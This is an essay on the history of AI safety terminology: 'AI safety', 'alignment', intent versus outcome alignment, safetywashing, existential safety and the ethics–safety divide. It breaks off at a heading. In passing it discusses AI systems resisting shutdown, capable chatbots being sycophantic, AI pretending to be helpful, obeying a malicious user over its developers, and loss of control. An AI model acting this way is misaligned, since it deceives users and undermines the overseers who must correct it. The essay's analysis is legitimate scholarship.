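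Amodei and colleagues explained why they set superintelligence aside. They wrote that much of the public discussion had been about "extreme scenarios", citing Bostrom's book as the example, and thought this could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They did not reject the larger worry. They called it prudent to develop an approach that would still apply as AI became more powerful, and hoped their research would help with both short-term and long-term risks. But several pages from the end of the paper, they placed Bostrom's institute and MIRI in a "Futurist Community" that worked "at a more philosophical level".

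This opened the subject to people who would never have joined that community. A researcher could work on side effects without having an opinion on an intelligence explosion, and a supervisor could approve the project because the result would be useful either way. In 2012 a LessWrong commenter had called the name "Center for AI Safety" a lie because the Singularity Institute did not work on existing AI. After 2016 that objection no longer applied to the field as a whole.

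The word "accident" leaves out some harms, though, because it is defined by what the designer intended. A system that does what its designer wanted and harms people anyway has not had an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists fairness, privacy and deliberate misuse as neighbouring topics, and Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on them, but under other headings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the definitions to real cases and looked for aspects of each failure that such schemes do not adequately address. The framing also gave less prominence to the danger that the people most worried about superintelligence had in mind, a machine able to keep its makers from shutting it down. The original paper treats this as an interesting problem in its own right, but not as one of its five.

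Years later, Krueger describes the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as a deliberate effort to make work on existential risk legitimate by broadening it to include such things as keeping driverless cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example and judges the effort partly successful. He also saw a drawback when he became a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, where the other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

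Krueger belongs to the community he describes, so he is a good witness to how its members talked. Amodei and colleagues instead explained their choice by saying that talk about extreme cases was imprecise, and their experiments suggest that they meant it. They also treated "AI safety" as a label already common "in public discussions". Both accounts can be true, since people may adopt a broad name because it suits their research and also be pleased that it makes them respectable. Bostrom expressed a similar hope, without the tactics, in the interview *Letter from Utopia*, where he said that the people who develop AI and the people who work on its safety should ideally "fuse into just one community".

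### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni would have been welcome in such a community. In 1994, he and Daniel Weld had published a paper on turning Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people into something a program could follow. *Concrete Problems* cites it as an early call for work on safety. But Etzioni thought Bostrom was frightening the public, and in 2016 he set out to show that experts disagreed with Bostrom.

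AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March, AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for a long record of contributions to AI. The questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, followed by one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose "In the next 10 years", six (7.5%) chose "In the next 10-25 years", 54 (67.5%) chose "In more than 25 years", and 20 (25%) chose "Never."

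In September Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so 92.5% of the respondents counted as agreeing with him.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked respondents for a date, not whether they saw a threat to humanity, and had then inferred that those who gave a distant date were not worried. Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years", but he was worried. Bostrom would presumably have counted as unworried too, since he had written that it was "no part of the argument" of his book that a breakthrough was near.

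Dafoe and Russell added that most people do not ignore climate change even though its worst effects are decades away. They noted that the article's headline could as easily have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", counting everyone who had given a date. They also cited a survey that Bostrom had used, which did ask the hundred most-cited AI researchers about consequences. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

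The reply is right about the inference. Etzioni's figures do bear on a different question, how urgently anyone should act, since someone who expects superintelligence in two hundred years could reasonably spend today's money on something else. But his third option grouped those people with anyone who expected it in 2042. The last category is more damaging to Bostrom's case, because a quarter of the respondents thought superintelligence would never come. Russell later said he was surprised to hear AI researchers, of all people, call such AI impossible.

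In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he conceded nothing else. Still, this argument was clearer than the one on the Extropians list in 1998. Both sides used the same word with the same definition, and one exchange was enough to show that they disagreed about whether a distant danger deserves attention.

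### Why researchers changed their minds

Between the AAAI panel and the survey, many AI researchers became more willing to discuss the long-term future of their field. Over the same years, the vocabulary changed from "singularity" to "superintelligence" and "AI safety". In Puerto Rico, Selman, who had co-chaired the panel, explained what had caused the shift.

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel's members had found them alarmist. Five years later, "a good fraction" of researchers felt differently. The main reason he gave was that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years.

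This mattered because researchers had built methods for reasoning and planning on the assumption that something else would identify what was around the machine, and nothing could. Selman said that even Stanley, a driverless car that Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, "drove around 'blind'". Once systems could recognise objects and speech, researchers could connect decades of older methods to them. The progress came from neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed vastly more data and computing power. Many researchers had given up on them, so the success was a surprise. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing on a scale new to the field.

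Selman used the old terms and did not mention any change. The session was about the "intelligence explosion", a term that the AAAI panel had treated with suspicion, and on one slide he recommended "Friendly AI by design", crediting Russell. Since a Cornell professor could show Yudkowsky's 2001 phrase to an audience of company founders, the phrase itself was probably not what had kept researchers away.

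One speaker's slides are limited evidence, and they explain why researchers thought human-level AI was getting closer, not why some came to fear it. Selman told Popular Science that same month that "fundamental barriers" might prevent machines from doing creative work such as programming or mathematics. Funding was also arriving. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the funder Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and in 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. A young researcher who chose the subject that year might have been responding to the progress, the grants or the friendlier name, and probably could not have told which of them mattered.

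The friendlier name changed what a sceptic could comfortably say. In July 2017, Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* quoted Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney who had signed the 2015 letter. He called Musk's remarks "alarmist", because most of the 300 researchers he had surveyed thought that machines as smart as humans were at least fifty years away. In 2009, members of the AAAI panel had wanted to reassure the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, whereas Walsh reassured readers that "a healthy research community" was already working to make sure that superintelligent machines would not pose an existential threat.

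## What "alignment" was meant to name and how its meaning spread, 2014 to 2026

MIRI was already using "alignment" while "AI safety" was spreading through the large laboratories. It had given up "singularity" in 2013 but kept calling its subject "Friendly AI". Rob Bensinger, who worked for the institute, recalls that Stuart Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014. The institute's writers still used "Friendly AI" in drafts on 23 October but had changed it to "aligned AI" by 20 November.

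The published record fits this account. In an essay that November, Russell wrote about a "value alignment problem". MIRI announced its research agenda on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), used "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Two researchers had already written about "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but hardly anyone cited it, and it is unclear whether Russell knew of it.

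### Why MIRI wanted a duller word

Bensinger says MIRI wanted a more neutral term than "Friendly AI," which was supposed to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct. The word "Friendly" made it sound as if the only difficulty was giving a machine the right values.

"Value alignment" had the same drawback. Of the three challenges Soares and Fallenstein listed, only specifying good goals was about values. The other two were building a system that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, and making sure it lets its programmers correct their mistakes. They thought researchers could already work on more questions about reliability than about the other two. Their example was a search program that engineers had used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, the program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift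 radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Better values would not have helped, because the engineers had not foreseen that solution.

Yudkowsky's page *AI alignment*, on the reference site Arbital, kept "value alignment problem" as Russell's name for the main subproblem and used "AI alignment" for the whole field. Yudkowsky compared the work to pointing a rocket in a particular direction. He thought "control problem", Bostrom's term, sounded adversarial, as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it. He rejected "AI safety" because it suggested an extra that engineers could add later, and pointed out that nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down. Russell had made the same point in his essay, where he compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion research. (Engineers do in fact study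 structural safety, but as part of designing structures, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted for AI.)

People outside the field were soon using Russell's version. Duck of Minerva's *the value alignment problems problem* (2017), a post on a blog about world politics, introduced it as the standard name after a conference on beneficial AI. The word "value" also caused a misunderstanding, and in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* Russell had to explain that nobody he knew of in the field wanted to install one universal set of human values in machines. Russell himself did not always call the subject "alignment". The subtitle of his 2019 book calls it "the Problem of Control".

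As soon as Russell's essay appeared, one LessWrong reader noticed that the new term had a commercial advantage. A firm whose trading software rewrites itself would want proof that the software would keep making money. It would find an institute that preserves an AI's goals more attractive than one that worries about the fate of humanity, even if both did the same research. The reader predicted the term's commercial appeal well, but most of the business went to other organisations.

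### Three meanings and a malicious user

Yudkowsky defined alignment very broadly, as the study of how to develop advanced AIs "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". This included, for example, estimating how quickly an AI might gain new abilities. Bensinger later called this broad sense "outcome alignment".

Paul Christiano wanted a name for a narrower problem. *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano, 2016) treated the three terms as increasingly specific. Safety included every risk from AI, control meant keeping an AI from pursuing the wrong thing, and value alignment meant learning how to build AI that shares human preferences. The following year, Bensinger started an email discussion among about a dozen people who used these terms and suggested replacing "control" with "alignment". Christiano agreed and renamed his blog.

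*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it "is trying to do" what the operator wants. In Christiano's example, a human assistant who buys apples because they think the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges, is mistaken but still aligned. Learning more about the boss would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. The definition also leaves out precautions such as locking an AI in a secure box, which deal with bad motives without changing them. Christiano admitted that his definition was "extremely imprecise", since nobody knew exactly what it meant for a machine to try to do something. By the time of an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he was calling this narrower idea *intent alignment*.

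Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a good reason for separating motives from competence. An AI that is trying to help will make mistakes, but it is much less likely to cause human extinction than a capable AI that is trying to do something else. Christiano's definition therefore isolates what may be the most urgent part of the problem.

People also used "alignment" as a name for the community worried about extinction and for whatever technical work that community did. According to Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, this was common before the word became mainstream.

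If a man asks an AI to help him make a virus that could kill millions of people, and the AI does as he asks, it is aligned with him in Christiano's sense, however terrible the result. In Yudkowsky's sense, its makers have failed at alignment. Someone who uses "alignment" as the name of a community is not describing the AI, but would probably call research on preventing the attack "alignment" if the virus might kill everyone.

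Even Christiano's answer depends on who counts as the operator. If the developers told the AI to refuse such requests and it obeys the man anyway, it is aligned with him but not with them. Similarly, a user who can't make an ordinary chatbot swear may call it badly aligned, even though it is behaving as the engineers who forbade swearing intended.

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay from 2023, treats the malicious user as an obvious limitation of intent alignment. This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks intent alignment is enough, but Christiano did not claim that an aligned AI would always be good for the world. One researcher who took a similar view of "safety" noted that "nuclear weapons safety" covers accidental explosions but not a launch that a president deliberately orders, even though such a launch would endanger everyone. Still, a listener who has not read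 the definition of "aligned" may take the word as praise.

### The argument over the original meaning

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written about these problems for years, objected to Christiano's narrow definition of "alignment". He argued that MIRI's broader use of the word came first, so anyone who said "AI alignment is the most urgent problem" might now be misunderstood. He also thought the narrow definition made some serious dangers look less important by classing them as problems of "competence" rather than "alignment".

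Dai doubted that an AI's good intentions would protect people from the harms it might cause. In his examples, AIs that sincerely try to help might give people so much power so quickly that human moral judgement cannot keep up. They might also invent entertainment far more addictive than video games, or produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

Christiano replied that these were real problems, but that people would need different methods to solve them. He wanted to be able to discuss them separately and compare their importance. He regretted writing that the problems he left out were "much less urgent", because he thought it was wrong to use a definition to set research priorities.

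The argument resumed in February 2023, when Krueger complained that people were treating "alignment" and "existential safety" as the same thing. Dai thought Christiano's narrower use had caused much of the confusion, probably unintentionally. He wanted people to return to the original definition, or to say something like "AI x-safety" where that would be too confusing. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky's definition was "extremely bad". He said it would include making an AI better at politics so that it doesn't accidentally start a war, all useful work on AI ethics, and even work that simply makes AI more capable, if that improved the outcome. He added that people who define a word so broadly "cannot complain about linguistic drift" when others apply it to almost anything.

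Dai was right that the broad sense came early. Christiano at first thought Yudkowsky's page was later than his own usage, then accepted that it was older. He had also used a fairly broad definition himself in *AI alignment topics*, a notice about research funding, which described alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". But he could point to MIRI's 2014 definition, which was close to his narrow one, and he argued that nearly all of MIRI's research fitted the narrow sense. Early usage was therefore too inconsistent to settle the dispute. Christiano had the better case on usefulness, because if alignment means whatever makes AI turn out well, nobody can say how alignment research differs from other AI research.

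Bensinger still defended the broad concept because it keeps researchers focused on the result they want rather than on a neat technical substitute. But he had "basically given up" on getting everyone to use the word the same way, and recommended saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when the difference matters.

### How alignment became part of making chatbots

The word spread quickly while they argued. Shah started the widely read *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018, and the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, took its name that July. Wikipedia's editors began using "alignment" for what they had called "motivation control" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. OpenAI and DeepMind were also using the word for their own research.

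After GPT-3 made it obvious that a capable language model might not follow instructions, many more researchers needed a word for fixing this. Krueger distinguishes their use of "alignment", which meant getting language models to do what people ask, from Christiano's, which meant building AI that *wants* to do what people ask. In the first sense, making a model more capable can count as aligning it.

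The Gradient describes how the training worked in 2023. Developers began with a model that could answer questions but might also produce obscenities. The model wrote two answers to the same request, and a judge chose the one that was more "helpful, harmless and honest". OpenAI used people as judges for ChatGPT, while Anthropic used an AI for Claude. The developers used many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers the judges would prefer, and used its predictions to improve the first.

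The essay calls much of this work "product development in disguise". Companies had long used focus groups to learn what customers liked, and the new method did something similar on a much larger scale. It also taught chatbots to give answers that sound good, which may not change what they are capable of or what they would do in an unfamiliar situation. The essay objects that a company could describe this work as progress toward preventing extinction when it was mostly solving a different problem. It does not object to companies improving their products, and it describes some of the people doing the work as sincere.

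*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compared "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an *empty signifier*, a term with no fixed meaning that rallies different groups because each can supply its own. The paper found that researchers wrote about aligning AI with people's standards, wants, motives, intentions, expectations and goals, or with the preferences people reveal, state or would ideally have. A few researchers used the term to mean preventing suffering or existential risk.

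Such a word can stay vague in a speech, but a company has to decide what it means when telling workers which answer to choose. Kirk and colleagues split that decision into two parts. The company can ask a broad question, such as which answer is better, or a specific one, such as which is more honest. It can then leave the workers to interpret the question or give them detailed rules. The rules the researchers found often had little to do with grand ideas about humanity. One set of guidelines for judging summaries preferred the present tense, and another favoured answers "which make you read less". A Google team took its definition of safety from the company's own principles. Each of these choices may be sensible for a product, but a particular organisation made it, and the phrase "aligned with human values" conceals which one.

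### Measuring "safetywashing"

If alignment now included making chatbots more useful, a company might improve its alignment score simply by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this. Its title refers to presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intended to mislead.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chatbots on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single scale along which the models differed most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so a model's position on it was a reasonable measure of its overall ability. They compared the models' ranking on that scale with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100%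 would mean the two rankings were identical, and one near zero that they were unrelated.

For alignment they used two popular tests. In Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. MT-Bench has 80 conversational questions, and an AI judges the answers by standards meant to match human preferences. The results for these and some of the other tests were:

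| Test | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users vote for | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
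| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, MT-Bench measured general ability about as well as the tests designed to measure it. The amount of computing used to train a model also predicted its MT-Bench score, with a correlation of 79.8%.

One possible explanation is that companies that can afford large models also spend more on aligning them. But MT-Bench scores also rose with general ability among "base" models, which had not been trained to be chatbots. The correlation there was 64.2%, and some of the best base models beat many chatbots. So a model could do well on a leading alignment test without any of the training that companies called alignment.

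This does not show that alignment in Christiano's sense is the same as ability. Both alignment tests give higher scores to answers that people like, which an AI that was only pretending to be helpful could also give. The sycophancy result makes the difference clearer, because the more capable chatbots were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues accept that dangerous cases of misalignment may persist as AI improves, but say that the usual tests miss them.

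"Safetywashing" proposed reserving the term "AI safety" for research goals that can be measured separately from general progress in AI. One objection is that a more capable AI is safer in some ways because it makes fewer accidental mistakes. The paper answered that companies will make AI more capable anyway, so safety research should add something that would not otherwise happen. Its results also gave reason not to judge a research subject by its name. Scores on tests of moral knowledge mostly tracked general ability, while scores on tests of moral behaviour and on the paper's chosen bias tests mostly did not. But a different version of one bias test had a 76.8% correlation with general ability. Google DeepMind had reported that version as a safety result, although the test's designers had included it only for comparison.

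### Attempts to get a precise term back

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, tried to separate the worry about extinction from both "safety" and "alignment". They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. One reason they gave was that most of the relevant work also helped with smaller, more concrete problems, so researchers explained it in terms of those. Another was that science fiction had made the subject embarrassing for some academics.

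They defined their subject by the outcome, human extinction, because it was relatively concrete and nearly everyone wanted to avoid it. They thought existing AI was too limited to cause extinction, but that some methods for making driverless cars safe might also work on much more powerful systems. Other methods might work only on current systems and give people a false sense of security. They thought even problems of fairness and accountability could eventually affect human survival, if AI gained enough influence over how people govern themselves.

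Critch and Krueger then examined the possible benefits and harms of 29 areas of research. Many of these areas involve several people or several AI systems, not just one machine obeying one person. Their dangerous scenarios include races between developers, people becoming too dependent on machines, and someone deliberately releasing a dangerous AI. The case of the man with the virus is therefore a matter of existential safety if enough lives are at stake, whether or not his AI counts as aligned.

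"AI existential safety" was meant to replace the less precise "AI safety", but it is awkward to say, and people easily shorten it to "AI safety". Dai noticed that even the longer term can mislead newcomers, because not every existential risk involves extinction.

Yudkowsky and others tried the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead. A question-and-answer page, *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, describes it as a facetious term for preventing AI from exterminating humanity, which they used because the other terms kept drifting towards smaller risks. By March 2023 a post on MIRI's own website referred to an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the institute's former term in brackets. The new name is hard to apply to smaller risks, since no company could plausibly use it to describe making a chatbot more polite. But a serious researcher could hardly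 put it on a grant application, and it did not catch on widely. It also commits its users to a strong claim. Some people who feared an AI takeover thought it might leave many humans alive, and warned against saying "kill everyone" without being confident of it.

Another writer proposed replacing "alignment" with two words: *aimability*, getting an AI to do what its owner intends, and *goalcraft*, working out which goals would be good for the world. The writer compared "alignment" to a field called "Gud Car Studies" that lumped together people who design engines and people who decide where to drive. In these terms, the AI that helps the man make his virus is perfectly aimable, and the failure is in goalcraft. The distinction is clear, but "intent alignment" and "value alignment" already came close to it, and people would have had to learn two unfamiliar words. Ren and colleagues listed the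 contrast between aimability and capability among "dubious intuitive arguments", because a verbal distinction could not show that a test measured one and not the other.

Other researchers have kept "alignment" and specified it more carefully. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says people will have solved the problem if they build superintelligent agents, avoid losing control of them, and become able to get their main benefits safely. Under this definition, neither banning superintelligence nor building one that nobody dares to use would solve the problem, though either might keep everyone safe. Carlsmith accepts that failure can be avoided without solving the problem.

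### "Not that crazy safety stuff"

Krueger used to think of "alignment" as the more specific word for work on extinction. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, he wrote that the term had overtaken "AI safety" in popularity and was closer to what researchers worried about existential risk meant. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (Krueger, 2026), he describes a researcher recently telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

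This is one remark from a researcher who may not have been typical, but it makes sense given how the use of both words had changed. Companies had made "alignment" an ordinary part of building a product, while many people had gone back to using "safety" as shorthand for preventing extinction. MIRI had chosen "alignment" to get away from "Friendly AI", and the word had become respectable enough for someone to use it to distance themselves from MIRI's worries, an example of dilution and perhaps also of capture.

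Krueger worries more about how people interpret a company's claim that its model is aligned. In his view, the claim means only that the model appears to its developers to be aligned, not that they can prove it or that their methods will work on a much more capable AI. The claim also does not establish whose intentions the AI will serve. An AI that faithfully serves a company, for instance, may help it make money in ways that are bad for everyone else.

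## The division between AI ethics and AI safety, 2016 to 2026

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of software that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left fairness to other researchers, who soon had their own conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

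In *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), Andrus, Dean and colleagues traced AI safety to a fear of extinction and fair machine learning to a fear of inequity. AI safety researchers tried to forecast what future machines could do and to give them goals that match people's, while fair machine learning researchers studied software already in use.

Fairness researchers had to decide what they meant by "fair". One definition requires software to treat similar people similarly, and another requires it to make errors at the same rate for different groups. Some definitions conflict, so somebody has to choose between them. That choice drew in lawyers and social scientists, and the field became willing to discuss whether to use some tools at all, such as facial recognition in policing.

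### What the labels implied

People came to call work on fairness "near-term" or "AI ethics", and work on extinction "long-term" or "AI safety". In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) criticised all four labels.

Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem suggests that it will pass, and can also hint that the people working on it are short-sighted. "Long-term" is flattering to the people it describes, and is probably wrong about the timing, since a failure to control AI could do serious harm within a decade. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 was arguably working on a nearer problem than someone trying to end racial discrimination in lending.

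"Ethics" is misleading because the belief that people should protect future generations is itself an ethical position. Using "safety" only for extinction causes the opposite problem, since it implies that a man wrongly arrested because of biased police software has not suffered a safety failure. Bristow and colleagues also thought "misalignment" was a euphemism for software that unfairly causes someone to lose a job.

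Several researchers had tried to reconcile the two sides before the division became a public quarrel. Seth Baum (2018), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that a different division mattered more, between "intellectualists", who build AI because it is interesting, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists could both be societalists, and both would gain if more AI researchers cared about the effects of their work. Baum's new names did not catch on.

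In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University kept the old labels "near-term" and "long-term" but argued that the two sets of concerns were connected. They used "near-term" for immediate and fairly well understood problems, such as privacy and bias, and "long-term" for more distant and uncertain ones. They thought research on explaining current systems might help people oversee later ones, and early government rules could shape what came afterwards.

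This use of the labels combined how soon a problem would arrive with how well people understood it. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone separated four distinctions that people had been making with one pair of words:

- **Capabilities.** Does the work concern existing AI or much more advanced systems?
- **Impacts.** Does it concern effects on society now or far in the future?
- **Certainty.** Are the problems well understood or speculative?
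- **Extremity.** Does it consider harms of every size or mainly the very large ones?

For example, a government might use today's facial recognition to keep itself in power for generations. This risk is "near-term" because the technology already exists, and "long-term" because the harm would be extreme and last far into the future. The four questions make it much easier to say what two researchers disagree about, but they don't provide a short name for a conference or a grant programme, and most people went on talking about two camps.

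### The pause letter and the reply

The dispute became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check.

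This letter was blunter than the one the institute organised in 2015. It asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate every job, "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or take control of civilisation. It eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures. According to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, Ó hÉigeartaigh signed it and explained why on the BBC.

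The letter's first sentence warned that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The institute cited a dozen works in support, beginning with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticised companies for building ever larger language models. The title refers to how these models put words together from patterns in their training text, without understanding what the words mean. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper.

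"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" did warn of risks to society, but the citation misrepresented what those risks were. Bender, a co-author, said on Twitter that the risks had never been about AI becoming too powerful, but about the concentration of power in a few people's hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to public information and the natural environment.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, and pointed out that they had themselves proposed ways to tell real media from synthetic. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered people towards imaginary "powerful digital minds", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They also objected to the institute's longtermism, the view that protecting the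 far future is a leading moral priority. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, they argued that the harms "are real and present" and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted a view of AI that benefited the institute's supporters. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said.

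The Future of Life Institute answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It denied ignoring present harms, among which it listed discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power. It also said it had supported the European Union's AI Act. The institute thought AI that could compete with the best people at almost any task might arrive sooner than many expected, but admitted it could be wrong.

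The letter mentioned propaganda and jobs, and some of its requests, such as making companies liable for harm, would have helped people whom AI was already hurting. But it did not mention discrimination, surveillance or the badly paid workers who filter hateful content for AI companies. DAIR had discussed those workers at its *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), less than two weeks before the letter spread. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, could easily have included them if it had wanted the support of the researchers it cited.

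### Whose harms should count as risks

The best argument for starting with present harms is that they are happening to people who can describe them. Researchers can study these harms, and regulators can identify who is responsible. In a Scientific American opinion piece, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Bender cited automated systems that disempower the poor and intensify the policing of Black and Indigenous families. Talk of uncontrollable minds may draw attention away from the company that built or bought such a system. It may also help the company, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful. The people with the most influence over research are the least likely to suffer from biased software, so they may find extinction easier to imagine than such harm.

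The best argument for including extinction is that it would kill these same victims along with everyone else. People can learn from a biased hiring program and correct the next one, but they may not get a second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence. If they don't, waiting for the kind of evidence that exists for discrimination would mean acting too late. Bristow and colleagues report that people on this side also complained that critics dismissed the danger with words like "fetish" and "spicy autocorrect" instead of explaining why it could not happen.

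Bristow and colleagues thought one of the main disagreements was about probability. The safety camp generally expects that someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while the ethics camp considers this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. A letter about such agents is a waste of attention if the chance is negligible, but if it is one in ten, leaving them out of what counts as "risk" is reckless. By 2026 "human-competitive" was no longer a fanciful description of AI, so that part of the 2023 reply no longer holds. The rest still does, because companies can exploit workers and concentrate power with a very capable machine at least as easily as with a less capable one.

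The camps also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off. This difference explains some of the mistrust between the camps, but a person can hold both concerns, because anyone who gives priority to the worst-off also has good reason to oppose human extinction.

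The most practical dispute was over whether concern about extinction and concern about present harms compete for money and attention. In experiments, researchers have since found little sign that warnings of extinction make readers care less about present harms, but research funding and ministers' time may be more limited than readers' sympathy.

The camps were never entirely separate. In 2023 FAccT, the fairness researchers' conference, published a statement asking policymakers to use its community's research to protect people from harmful AI. Gebru signed it, as did Krueger and Critch, who had proposed the term "AI existential safety", and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had signed the pause letter. The statement was easy to agree with, like the letter of 2015, so the signatures show goodwill more than a shared view of the dangers.

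### TESCREAL

While one side was arguing about risks, some of its members had begun to name the other side's beliefs. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" while writing a paper about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, as Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. The letters stand for seven movements:

- **Transhumanism**, the wish to overcome the limits of the human body and mind with technology.
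- **Extropianism**, the version of transhumanism that the Extropy Institute promoted.
- **Singularitarianism**, the hope of bringing about the Singularity.
- **Rationalism**, here the community around LessWrong.
- **Cosmism**, which looks forward to spreading intelligence through space.
- **Effective altruism**, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.
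- **Longtermism**.

Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members and ideas, and that together they explain why people want to build AGI and think it so important. Some critics go further and trace the whole concern with extinction to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

The acronym TESCREAL describes a real network, since Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all wrote for the Extropians list. But people in the network have wanted very different things, from speeding up the Singularity to halting the most advanced AI. The acronym may explain where they got some of their ideas, but not what they want governments to do, since it covers both aims.

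Bristow and colleagues record two objections: that the term conflates distinct ideas, and that efforts to prevent a catastrophe can be worthwhile whatever else their supporters believe. For example, an argument that people could lose control of a machine is no weaker because the person making it also hopes to live for ever.

Defenders of the term can answer that beliefs affect priorities, because anyone who counts trillions of possible future people can make even a tiny risk of extinction outweigh almost any present injustice. This is a reasonable criticism of arguments that depend on such numbers, but it does not apply to the Singularity Institute's 2010 argument about machines competing with people for resources, which would matter just as much to someone who cared only about people alive today.

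Organisations that worried about AI risk had spent years choosing names that avoided any association with the Extropians. Their critics then invented a name for them that was meant to evoke it. This was a deliberate use of stigma, though the association had some historical basis.

### Measuring the division

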